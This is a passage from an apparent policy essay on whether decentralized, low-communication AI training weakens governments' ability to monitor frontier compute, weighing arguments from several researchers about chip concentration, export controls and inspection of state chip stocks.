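Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* makes the most reassuring case. Compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that only about a dozen companies own enough chips for frontier training, however many buildings those chips are in. A government can monitor those companies' chip purchases and ask cloud providers to share information about customers who rent from several providers at once.

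This is convincing for companies that operate openly. But Transformer also reports that connecting small sites would require large, conspicuous fibre projects, which conflicts with the evidence in earlier sections that DiLoCo can run over ordinary connections. The article itself warns that a shift to reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder.

Kryś and colleagues are more worried, especially about networks without a central coordinator. They point out that such a network has no obvious operator to hold responsible, and that nobody can switch it off because it can reorganise itself when some of its machines disappear. A state programme does have somebody in charge. But if the state refuses to stop, other countries would have to disable enough of the sites to halt the training, which is much harder with 625 sites than with eight. Scher and colleagues want countries to concentrate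 their chips in a limited number of places, partly so that other countries could disable the chips if necessary.

Kryś and colleagues nevertheless expect controls on chips to remain useful. Low-communication methods change where the chips can be, but they do not reduce the number needed. Export controls limit how many chips a country can accumulate regardless of how it arranges them.

Epoch AI doubts that decentralised projects will gather enough chips to compete with the largest companies. That forecast is reasonable for volunteers, but it hardly applies to a state, which can buy chips or order its companies to hand them over. Companies are easy to monitor because there are only a dozen large chip owners, but a state could get covert chips from those owners. Foreign inspectors would then need to be able to check the owners' stocks without relying on the government's figures.
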